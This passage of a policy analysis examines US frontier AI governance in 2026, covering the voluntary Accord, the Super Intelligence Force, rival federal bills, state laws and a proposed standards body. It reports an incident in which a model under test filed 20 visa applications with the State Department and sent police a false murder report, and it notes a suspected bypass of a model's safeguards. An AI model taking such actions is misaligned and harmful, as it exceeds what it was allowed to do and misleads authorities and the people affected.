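President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The Accord is not a statute, regulation or contract, so these descriptions have no legal effect. It contains no penalties and gives nobody a right to sue. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Trump also told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the anger of a president whose administration had already punished Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could also enforce the promise indirectly, through the American law against deceiving consumers, which it has used against firms that broke their published privacy promises. The FTC could argue that a developer misled its customers if it advertised an outside audit and never commissioned one. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were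 not "robust", because the Accord gives no test for that word.

### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Clayton chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

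These members give the Force connections to intelligence, consumer protection, military technology and federal hiring. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. All four also run large organizations.

The president promised that the Force would coordinate the government's contact with consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Eleven days later, the White House account of the first meeting, as reported by NDTV, added civil liberties advocates and federal and state law enforcement to the list and left out religious organizations. Under both lists, outsiders advise the Force, whose members are federal officials. The White House has not said how a consumer group could put an item on the agenda or learn what became of its advice.

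The Force's main task is to report to the president within 120 days. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that period began on October 15, when the group adopted its charter, so the report should be due around February 12, 2027. The report will recommend how the federal government should oversee AI, covering both existing laws and steps Congress might take. The Force will also review how companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) to federal authorities, according to Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

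Outside experts will contribute through the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The Force asked the council to assess risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The Force also plans a committee to coordinate law enforcement and consumer protection, with members from the Justice Department and the FTC. The Force lacks the legal powers that both agencies have over companies.

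### The first test of the Force

The Force had to deal with an incident before its first official meeting. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. A Claude model had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing. According to TVN24's Polish news report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. The State Department processed none of the applications, and the model did not breach the department's systems.

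The Force's leaders responded with a public statement to the whole industry. They said that companies must promptly disclose such incidents and repair the damage, that this duty was "not optional", and that they would not tolerate late reports. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. It went further than the Accord, which contains no promise to report incidents, and it applied to companies that had never signed the Accord. But TVN24, citing Axios, noted that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

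On October 17, Clayton described the government as "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) also quotes him telling developers whose products hack websites, "you are responsible". He cited the visa applications as a reason the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting. The Force had discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting two days earlier.

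The episode supports both sides. Officials reached Anthropic at once and told it to help the affected organizations, without needing a new law. But they didn't learn until October about an application filed in May, and then only because Anthropic told them. The Force could demand prompt reports from then on, but it had no independent way to find out whether another company was keeping quiet about something similar.

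### The deadlines of December 3

The Accord contained no dates. On December 3, members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the first dates. (SpaceX now appears in place of xAI.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments from the White House statement. The last column of the table shows what each commitment leaves undecided.

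| Deadline | Commitment by each company | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Size, powers and access to unreleased models |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, when the audit ends and who sees it |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls must work |
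| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What happens if it does not meet or finds a breach |

The dates are progress because anyone can check on January 1 whether a company has named an auditor. They also show that the convener can go back to the companies and get more from them. Two months after signing a page of general promises, all six accepted specific tasks, three of which were due within four weeks.

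The steps are in an odd order, however. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards those auditors would check. An auditor who helped shape the standards might improve them, but would then be partly judging their own work. The board committees are supposed to meet by January 31 to review compliance, but few auditors could finish a serious examination by then. The committees will probably have to rely mostly on what managers and the new internal teams tell them.

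The commitment on board meetings is also weaker than the rest. According to the White House statement, as reported by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026), each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by that date, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept the commitment.

The biggest omission is that neither document sets a deadline for the audit or requires that the Force, Congress or the public get a copy of the auditor's report, which the Accord sends to the board committee. If an auditor found in April that a company's controls had failed, the company could keep the finding to itself without breaking the Accord. The October statement might require the company to report an actual incident, but not a weak control that had not yet caused harm. The Force's report is due in mid-February, so the Force may have to recommend a system of oversight before it has seen any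 audit results.

### What a president cannot do alone

A president faces three limits that persuasion cannot remove. He cannot create new legal duties for private companies without authority from the Constitution or a statute. He cannot appropriate money, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. He cannot prevent his successor from undoing what he has done.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI safety ran into the first and last of these limits. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Biden could require this only because the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, lets presidents demand certain information from industry. The order could not give the government a general power to inspect developers or stop a release.

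Biden's order also lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Seventeen months later, he signed Executive Order 14409, which brought back part of the idea in voluntary form. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a "full circle." During those 17 months, developers had no federal order to plan around. A statute would have been much harder to remove, because repeal needs a majority in both houses of Congress.

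The Accord is even easier to abandon. A new president could dissolve the Force on their first day in office, and the current one could lose interest before then. The promises could lapse without any formal act.

Presidents can sometimes get around a lack of authority by using an old law for a new purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Export law deals with foreign access, so the department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Hendrix points out that foreign allies were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. A law written for AI might have let officials order a repair while letting those allies keep access.

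Like Frazier and Rozenshtein, Hendrix argues that the government's "ad hoc and wild swings" show the need for a more stable system. Personal access seems to have mattered a great deal in 2026. According to the Journal, the action against Anthropic followed concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. A few phone calls had delayed the June order, and a conversation at dinner led to the Accord. Supporters value the speed of this approach, but it is fast partly because it skips the steps at which outsiders could object.

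The Force can commission reports and hold meetings with existing staff, but it would need an appropriation to fund a laboratory that could repeat a company's tests. Without such a laboratory, officials who doubt an auditor's report have few ways to check it.

### Whether informal agreement prepares the ground for law

Defenders of the Accord can accept all these limits and reply that the informal agreement comes first and the law later. Companies that have already hired auditors and set up board committees would find a legal requirement cheaper to meet. They would also have a reason to support one, since it would impose the same costs on rivals that never signed. Legislators could see which parts of the arrangement worked and copy them. The Accord leaves room for a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

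The 2023 order offers some support. The Commerce Department established the AI Safety Institute soon after Biden signed the order. The institute had staff and working relationships, and it survived the order's revocation and became CAISI. According to the accounting firm EY, CAISI made voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 for access to models before release.

It is harder to show that voluntary promises lead to binding law. Biden obtained safety commitments from leading companies in July and September 2023, and several states later passed AI safety laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, shares many principles with the Accord, including risk management inside companies and independent outside evaluation. But the bill also shares these principles with the state laws, and California and New York passed theirs before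 the Accord existed, so the Accord's drafters may have borrowed from the states. The firm attributes the state laws partly to more powerful models and recent cyber breaches.

A voluntary agreement can also delay a law, because the law's opponents can cite the agreement when arguing against it. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reported that President Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI while praising the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Clayton's interest in mandatory incident reporting suggests that this position could soften on at least one point, but it took an embarrassing incident at a government department to prompt that interest.

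The Accord would be much more useful to legislators drafting a law if they could see which controls failed in the first audits, how long the audits took and what access the auditors needed. The Force could ask the six companies to publish a summary of each audit, without details that would help an attacker, and could set a date for publication as it did for hiring auditors.

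## Congress gives the job to a civilian agency

The president can ask the six signatories of the Accord to publish what their auditors find, but Congress could require it and could also bind companies that never signed. Supporters of a statute argue that an overseer also needs money, a secure existence and a public procedure for making rules, and that only Congress can provide them.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute could authorize much more. It could also let the agency charge companies fees and pay specialists above the normal civil service scale.

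A body that exists by executive decision can lose its purpose the same way. Officials have renamed CAISI twice since its founding. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a forecast by the law firm WilmerHale, expects the new Congress to ask how recent changes in leadership and staff have affected CAISI's capacity and independence. A statute would fix the agency's duties until Congress changed them.

The procedural argument rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally requires a federal agency writing a binding rule to publish a proposal, take comments from anyone and give reasons for its final choice. People affected by the rule can then challenge it in court. Developers that the White House left out of its August briefing could have read such a proposal and objected. But the process often takes a year or more.

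A civilian technical body can also publish its methods. If CAISI describes how it tests a model for hacking skills, a university can run the same test, find a mistake and report it. Nobody outside the government can do that with the NSA's classified benchmark. Some tests, such as those for biological weapons, depend on secrets, so a civilian agency would still need help from the security agencies. But CAISI is a civilian body, and by November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research, so a law would have to require the agency to publish.

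### Four proposals from June 2026

Four plans for a federal law appeared in June 2026. On June 2, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it calls a blueprint. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) on June 10. On June 25, the House Science Committee approved a narrower bill by Obernolte that would put CAISI into law.

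The draft act came after Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos had moved her to act.

| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework | Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | CAISI | The developer, then an independent evaluator | The developer, then a private auditor with a CAISI license | CAISI, by agreement with developers |
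| What triggers a test | The public release of one of the most capable models | A regular cycle, with a risk report at least every six months | An audit every six months, with extra ones after an incident or major change | Nothing in law |
| Can the agency stop a release? | No, it can only recommend changes | Yes, under several of the options offered | No, but attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction | No |
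| What happens if the test is late | The developer may release the model | A missing evaluation is a violation that the agency can act on | Audits do not hold up releases | No deadline exists |
| What becomes of state law | It gives way on the same frontier risks once a federal framework is in place | It stands unless Congress passes a rigorous law, and then gives way only on the matters that law covers | Laws on AI model development lapse for three years | It stands |

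### How much power the agency would have

OpenAI proposes making testing compulsory but letting developers decide whether to release their models. CAISI would first build up its staff, computers and credibility. After that, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate each model and its safeguards before public release. The developer would also have to publish CAISI's findings and how it had responded to them. OpenAI argues that good oversight needs many sources of expertise rather than a single gatekeeper.

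Khan (2026) offers the most detailed criticism of this design in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading for the Institute for Security and Technology that has the same title as the blueprint. Khan accepts that publicity and the threat of lawsuits could discipline companies in most cases. A company that released a model despite a published government warning would look bad in court if the model then hurt someone. But the worst risks, such as a biological attack, are the reason for having the test, and a lawsuit afterward would not undo the attack.

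Khan also objects to OpenAI's proposal to let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI misses the legal deadline, even because of a staff shortage. The requirement would therefore have the least effect when the agency was busiest. Khan suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission. The American AI Security Act, the bill that would give testing to the NSA, allows one 30-day extension before the developer may go ahead.

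Anthropic's framework would make developers bear the consequences of delays. It covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to hire an outside evaluator with no financial interest in it. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the staff and publish its own review.

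A government agency could then act if it found one of four faults:

- The company had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator lacked independence or skill.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

A developer would risk a penalty for rushing its evaluator, so it would have a reason to start the evaluation early. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer whose model might do badly has some reason to hope CAISI runs late.

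Penalties under Anthropic's framework could range from fines to a ban on new releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Khan compares the regime to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The comparison is loose, because an aircraft design needs approval before it can carry passengers, while a developer under Anthropic's framework could release a model unless the agency stepped in. Anthropic also presents the power to block as a set of options rather than a firm recommendation. One option would require the agency to sue before imposing any penalty. Another would bar it from acting on its own view of a model's danger, so it could act only on the listed faults. With both limits in place, the agency could do little if its experts disagreed with a lenient evaluator.

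According to the *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft act would have CAISI write voluntary guidelines, study AI systems and license private auditors. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and submit to audits. They would also have to report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a life was in imminent danger. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would create no government test before release, so the civilian agency would mainly supervise auditors. That requires fewer testers than OpenAI's plan but leaves the government with less direct knowledge of the models.

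The CAISI bill would require much less of companies, which may explain why the committee approved it unanimously. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called that sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, the figure in the draft act, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law each year, and could appropriate less.

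### What California, New York and Illinois require

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have already passed the kind of law that Congress is debating. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times Anthropic's proposed threshold, and place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

Such a developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, the restrictions on it and the results of risk assessments. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents. These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single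 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

The differences are mostly in deadlines, penalties and checks. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the three laws with the draft act. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition*, the Illinois audit is the first of its kind that a state has required.

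| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Filing of ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes |

New York also requires more detail than California. Under its law, developers must describe their safety measures "in detail", while California's law requires them to describe their "approach". New York's law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers and require companies to give them an anonymous way to do so.

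None of the three laws has state officials test a model or approve its release. New York's legislature passed a version in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the ban was dropped in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found more generally that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. If Congress only copied the state laws, it would create a national system of disclosure, with audits if it followed Illinois, but no agency that tests models.

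### The case for one national rule

OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would now adopt the rules that states tried first and agreed on. The federal law would then preempt (override) state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep their powers over other matters, such as protecting children and the effects of data centers.

The company mainly argues that the most serious dangers cross state borders. A model that helps someone attack a power grid threatens Illinois as much as California, wherever its developer is based. Only the federal government has the classified intelligence, weapons experts and relations with allies to deal with such threats. A single law would also give developers certainty, since they could build one compliance system instead of following fifty legislatures.

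Others make economic arguments. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned at a December panel that states might define AI products differently and that the confusion would cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft act, said a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could make the country fall behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

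These arguments apply better to AI regulation in general than to the three frontier laws. Most duties in those laws fall on companies with revenue above $500 million, so they barely affect small businesses. The laws are also similar enough that a developer can satisfy all three by following the strictest rule on each point. For example, it could report every incident within 72 hours and commission the audit that Illinois requires. The case for a national rule is stronger when it concerns laws that states might pass later. If twenty states wrote their own tests for hacking skills, each with its own threshold, a developer could spend months repeating similar work.

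Opponents of preemption argue that states act when Congress does not. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk that restricting state lawmakers would be "a generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, also opposed the clause. At the December panel, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks but objected to a three-year freeze on state action, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

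Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, proposed a compromise at the same event. Congress would match the strongest protections that any state had passed, and the federal law would override a state law only where a company could not obey both. The federal law would set a minimum, so Illinois could keep a stricter audit. Companies would lose some of the certainty they want, because any state could still add duties.

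Anthropic takes a position between OpenAI's and Butler's. It opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Even then, states would lose only the functions that Congress had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and courts would resolve unclear cases in the states' favor. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the announcement and noted that President Trump had urged Congress to supersede the state rules. The Cato Institute prefers broad preemption but accepts in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a narrow version would be better than none.

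How much state law a preemption clause blocks depends on its wording. The draft act would suspend state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models and leave in place those that regulate their use. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many laws do both. A state might order companies to keep chatbots from encouraging self-harm. That looks like a rule about use, but a developer might have to retrain its model to comply, and could then argue in court that the state was regulating development. Even so, the draft is far narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

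### What OpenAI's text leaves out

Khan's broadest objection is that the blueprint reads like a list of duties, although it describes things that must be built in sequence, much of which must be finished before the duties can take effect.

Some definitions are missing. "Severe risk" determines which dangers companies must test for and which warnings by employees the law protects, but OpenAI never defines it. Suppose a company fired an engineer who had warned that a model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The engineer would have to show that the warning concerned a severe risk, and the court would have no definition to apply. "Critical safety incident" is also undefined. Khan draws a comparison with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that must be reported under that law.

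The blueprint also depends on test methods that do not exist yet. OpenAI gives special weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. It wants companies to report their progress toward it and independent assessors to check the reports. There is no agreed way to measure that progress, and OpenAI asks CAISI to create one with the developers. Khan warns that whoever designs the measurement decides in practice what counts as dangerous. She would still include the companies, which have most of the expertise, but she wants published methods, outside validation, and a rule that the public body makes the final choice.

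OpenAI wants CAISI to certify private assessors and give some of them start-up grants. Khan asks why the government should create an industry to inspect about five companies when its own staff could inspect them directly. Civil servants would not depend on the developers for fees and could work more easily with secret material. But CAISI would have to hire many of them from the companies they would inspect, and the blueprint has no rules on conflicts of interest or on how soon they could return to those companies.

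The most serious danger is that Congress could end state laws before the federal duties meant to replace them begin. It can override state laws with one sentence that takes effect at once, but developing test methods and training assessors takes years. In the meantime, California's SB 53, which is already in force, would no longer apply, and no government would be overseeing these risks by law.

Some of these faults are easier to repair than others. The blueprint is an outline, and OpenAI wants Congress to start from the three state laws, which already define catastrophic risk with numbers. Congress could copy those definitions and, as Khan acknowledges, could also copy the duties to publish and report straight away. But legislators cannot supply measurement by drafting a law. OpenAI says preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean when the president signs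 it or when the agency is ready to enforce it. Congress could resolve this ambiguity by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill makes changes to the draft that are relevant to each of the disputes above.

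The Secretary of Commerce would choose a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the system in place of CAISI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026). The duties would rise with a company's size. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would need a published safety framework and a yearly audit, and those that had spent $10 billion would also need a licensed organization to assess their safety continuously. Each tier also has a revenue test. Unlike the Accord, the act would require companies to publish the audit reports, with some redactions.

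Unlike the draft, the bill would also let the government stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Disobeying an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

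This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. If the clause had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the Commerce Department needed such an order before forcing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Officials might have answered that their reason for acting was foreign access, not imminent catastrophe.

The Cato Institute wants a stricter limit. In its November analysis, it argues that the government should have to persuade a judge before shutting down a model, since officials could otherwise punish a company whose products they disliked. Judges already approve searches at short notice, so this requirement could work even in an emergency. But a judge would need technical advice within hours to weigh a claim about, say, a model's skill with viruses.

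The emergency power has drawn attention away from other important details of the bill, including its computing threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets the Under Secretary raise that number but not lower it. Anthropic notes in its framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. If it does, developers could train dangerous models below the threshold, and the agency could not lower it to cover them.

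The bill would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors. Its preemption clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the clause took effect on enactment, developers could go for up to a year without a legal duty to have a safety framework, which is the gap Khan described.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 259 Democratic seats to 173 Republican ones in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

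That includes the FRONTIER Act. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. The CAISI bill has got further with its unanimous committee vote, but it would have to start again too.

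A contested bill needs more than a majority to become law. In the Senate, opponents can block most bills by filibuster, a refusal to end debate that takes 60 votes to overcome. President Trump, who has ruled out federal regulation of AI, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. To override a veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

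Wiblin thinks that 60 votes are probably within reach, since several Republican senators have pressed for action on AI, but that an override would be very hard without weakening the bill. In September, before the election, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating an AI safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, according to a Semafor article cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

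The obvious deal would have Congress override state AI laws, as the president wants, and impose binding duties on developers, as Democrats want. The original draft made this kind of trade. But Democrats now have less reason to make concessions for Republican votes in the House. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, much as Butler proposed, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. It would be easier to pass in the House, but the president would have less reason to sign it.

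Rival bills would also give the job to different agencies. Crowell & Moring list a plan by Senator Mark Warner for NIST to lead model testing, and another by Representative Ted Lieu to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new federal agency to protect the public.

Congress could provide money sooner than it creates legal duties. It has to pass bills each year to fund the government and the military, and presidents find them hard to veto. Wiblin suggests adding proper funding for CAISI to one of these bills. That would pay for more testers without Congress having to settle the argument over preemption first, but the testers would still need each company's permission to test its models.

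States may pass their own frontier AI laws before Congress acts. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November, Lau and colleagues report, and many of the winners had campaigned on technology. Each new state law would strengthen the companies' argument about a patchwork, and would also give one more state a reason to resist a federal law that overrode its own.

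## An independent standards body and outside auditors

If a law requires AI companies to hire auditors, someone must decide what the auditors check and who is qualified to do the work. One proposal gives both decisions to a specialized body outside the government and the companies. Private auditors would check developers against that body's standards, and the state would penalize any developer that failed or refused an audit.

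The argument for this arrangement is that each party does the work it is best suited to. A body outside the civil service can pay engineers nearly as much as OpenAI or Google does. It can replace a test within weeks of learning that models have become too capable for it, much faster than a federal agency can change a rule. If its charter and funding are secure, a new president cannot stop it from publishing, and an angry developer cannot cut off its money. It needs no enforcement powers of its own, because Congress could make its approval a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States. Congress would pass that law once, and the body would keep the technical details up to date.

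### The Hassabis proposal

On June 17, 2026, G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of leading AI companies in Evian, France. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. President Trump and three cabinet members discussed a US-led effort on global standards at the same lunch, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

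In July, Hassabis gave the details in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the money, since large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power.

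The body would first choose benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reached the threshold would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights were open or closed. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for cyber and biological dangers, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. It would revise the tests about every quarter. Developers would help write the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

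This plan covers open-weight models, which the White House framework of August left out. Its weak point is the move from voluntary to compulsory testing, because Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests had become reliable enough, and the companies funding the body might never think so. Foreign developers are another difficulty. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that he gives them only one reason to submit, access to the American market. That reason is weak for a company that gives its weights away, because Americans could still download them from abroad.

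The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. In October he told a summit in Dublin that even researchers disagree about what the risks are and how big. He concluded that testing needs a framework that can adapt faster than regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the same audience that the industry had to get over its "allergy" to regulation.

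### The Brookings reply

Two weeks after the G7 lunch, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), which urges governments to accept the offer with two changes. The commentary argues that governments and civil society must have seats in the process, with governments overseeing it, and that the results must be enforceable, since a standard that companies may ignore is "only a suggestion".

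Brookings argues that a single set of technical rules would save AI companies money because they sell worldwide. Technical rules alone would solve the companies' problem and let governments appear to be acting, so Brookings also wants standards for how companies behave. A standard might require a company to let outside developers connect to its models and obtain computing power, and auditors would check that it did.

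With those additions, the body could lose the speed that makes it attractive. It would need more members and longer negotiations if it had to settle disputes about competition as well as test models for hacking skills. The demand for enforcement, however, applies just as much to a body that deals only with safety.

### The companies' own version

OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 and that it would have no government oversight (cited in Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

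Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. Five days after The Information's report, Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord, which does not include a regulator.

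The planned authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its founders had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. As planned in September, the authority would meet neither of Brookings' conditions, because three companies were designing it and nobody had set out how it would enforce anything.

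### Who enforces standards in finance

Supporters of a standards body often point to finance, where private or informal bodies write rules for banks and brokers. Banks and brokers obey these rules because a government backs each body that writes them.

FINRA can fine a brokerage firm or expel it. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to be members. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. An AI body would need both compulsory membership and a federal supervisor, and the companies' plan has neither. FINRA collects fees from about 3,000 firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. A body that depended on five or six developers would find it much harder to replace a member that left.

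The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering but has no power over banks. Its member governments review one another's laws and publicly list the countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. This pressure works because almost every country needs the international banking system. Most governments have no frontier AI law for others to review, and there is no agreed penalty for a country that lets its AI developers ignore a standard.

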